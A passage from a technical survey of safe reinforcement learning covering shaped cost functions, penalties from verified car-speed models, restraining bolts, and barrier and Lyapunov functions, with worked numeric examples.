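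There is also reason to doubt that the shaping terms cancel here. The backup policy doesn't discount costs before a violation, so that a late violation counts as much as an early one, but the formula for C′ multiplies v(q′) by γ. MASA's *Shaped Cost Function* documents the same formula and sets γ to 0.99 by default. If the program follows these formulas, each step adds a cost of −(1 − γ)v(q′) that later steps don't cancel.

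With γ = 0.95 and the automated scores above, an agent that stays on ordinary squares for 250 steps accumulates a cost of about −11. The total keeps falling as the run gets longer, so the cost estimates have no stable value to converge to. With the cycle-based potential, ordinary squares leave no leftover cost. This difference could explain why only the automated potential made RECREG less stable, but nobody has tested that explanation. To match the backup policy's discounting, the shaping term before a violation should be v(q′) − v(q).

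### Penalties from a verified model of a car

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out that in research on reward shaping, "safe" means that the extra reward won't harm learning, not that the agent won't harm people or property. Several methods aim for safety in the everyday sense by adding rewards meant to change which policy is best.

In *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Qian and Mitsch derive a reward for controlling a car's speed from a hybrid-system model, which combines a controller's discrete decisions with continuous motion. They prove that any controller that follows the model stays safe. Software then converts the model into a formula that scores each action by how far it lies inside or outside the safe range. The agent receives only the ordinary task reward unless its action violates the formula, in which case the program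 adds the negative score to that reward.

Suppose a car travelling at 29 m/s must not exceed 30 m/s within the next second. Accelerating at 0.5 m/s² scores 0.5 and leaves the reward unchanged, while 3 m/s² scores −2 and reduces the reward by 2. The extra reward isn't potential-based, because the agent doesn't get those 2 points back in later steps. It is a penalty that grows with the violation.

Qian and Mitsch leave out the positive scores because an agent would get the most reward from them by staying far inside the safe range, which could make it too cautious to make progress. A potential that rewards only safety raises the same concern, but the problem is more serious with positive scores because, unlike potential-based bonuses, they would never cancel. Even a fully trained agent could therefore prefer excessive caution.

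The proof covers controllers that follow the model, but the reward doesn't force the agent to do so. Whether the agent does so depends on the size of the penalty relative to the task reward, and Qian and Mitsch offer ways to rescale the penalty. One of them cubes the negative scores, which raises a penalty of 2 to 8 but lowers a penalty of 0.5 to 0.125, so it penalizes small violations less.

### Restraining bolts

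The restraining bolt, named after a term from science fiction, is the method mentioned earlier in which an outside authority rewards an agent for following the authority's rules. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018), the agent learns its task from one set of features of the world, and the authority writes its rules in temporal logic over a set that may be different.

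Purely potential-based shaping can't make an agent obey rules that its original reward gives it no reason to follow. De Giacomo and colleagues show that, under general circumstances, an agent given an extra reward that isn't purely potential-based can learn to conform to the rules "as much as possible". This result doesn't rule out violations during training or when the rules conflict with the task.

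### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A barrier function can be used to prove that a policy is unlikely to reach an unsafe state. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani, 2026) describes it as a function that is low at the start and high in unsafe states, and that decreases on average with each step. If a barrier function B is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and never increases on average from one step to the next, then the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most B(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state.

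In the two-route example, let B be 0.25 at S, 1 at H and 0 elsewhere. If the agent takes the short route with probability p, the average value of B after the first step is p. The condition therefore holds when p is at most 0.25, and it guarantees that the agent enters H on no more than a quarter of runs.

This guarantee is lost when the same function is used as a potential, because potential-based shaping doesn't force the agent to satisfy the barrier condition at every step. With Φ = −B and γ = 0.9, moving from S to H earns a bonus of −0.9 + 0.25 = −0.65, while moving to A earns 0.25. Like any low potential at a hazard, this deters a beginner. It doesn't deter a fully trained agent that has no cost limit, because the discounted bonuses total 0.25 on both routes.

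A designer could also subtract a multiple of B from the reward at each step. Unlike potential-based shaping, this can change the best policy, but it has the same weaknesses as any fixed penalty, according to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025).

A program can get stronger protection by using the barrier to restrict actions. Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021) use a safety layer that replaces each unsafe action with a nearby safe one in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*. The layer lets them learn the task reward separately from the safety constraints. In their experiments, it kept the agent safe during training and guided its exploration. When the dynamics are unknown, Majumdar and colleagues learn the barrier and the policy together and use the barrier to identify violations during exploration. The protection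 then depends on how accurate the learned barrier is.

A Lyapunov function can also serve as either a shaping potential or a safety constraint. In control theory, it typically falls as a system approaches a desired state, so its negative can be used as a potential that guides the agent there. Shaping with that potential preserves the best policy but doesn't limit risk. Chow and colleagues' method instead gets its safety guarantee by using a Lyapunov function to constrain every new policy.
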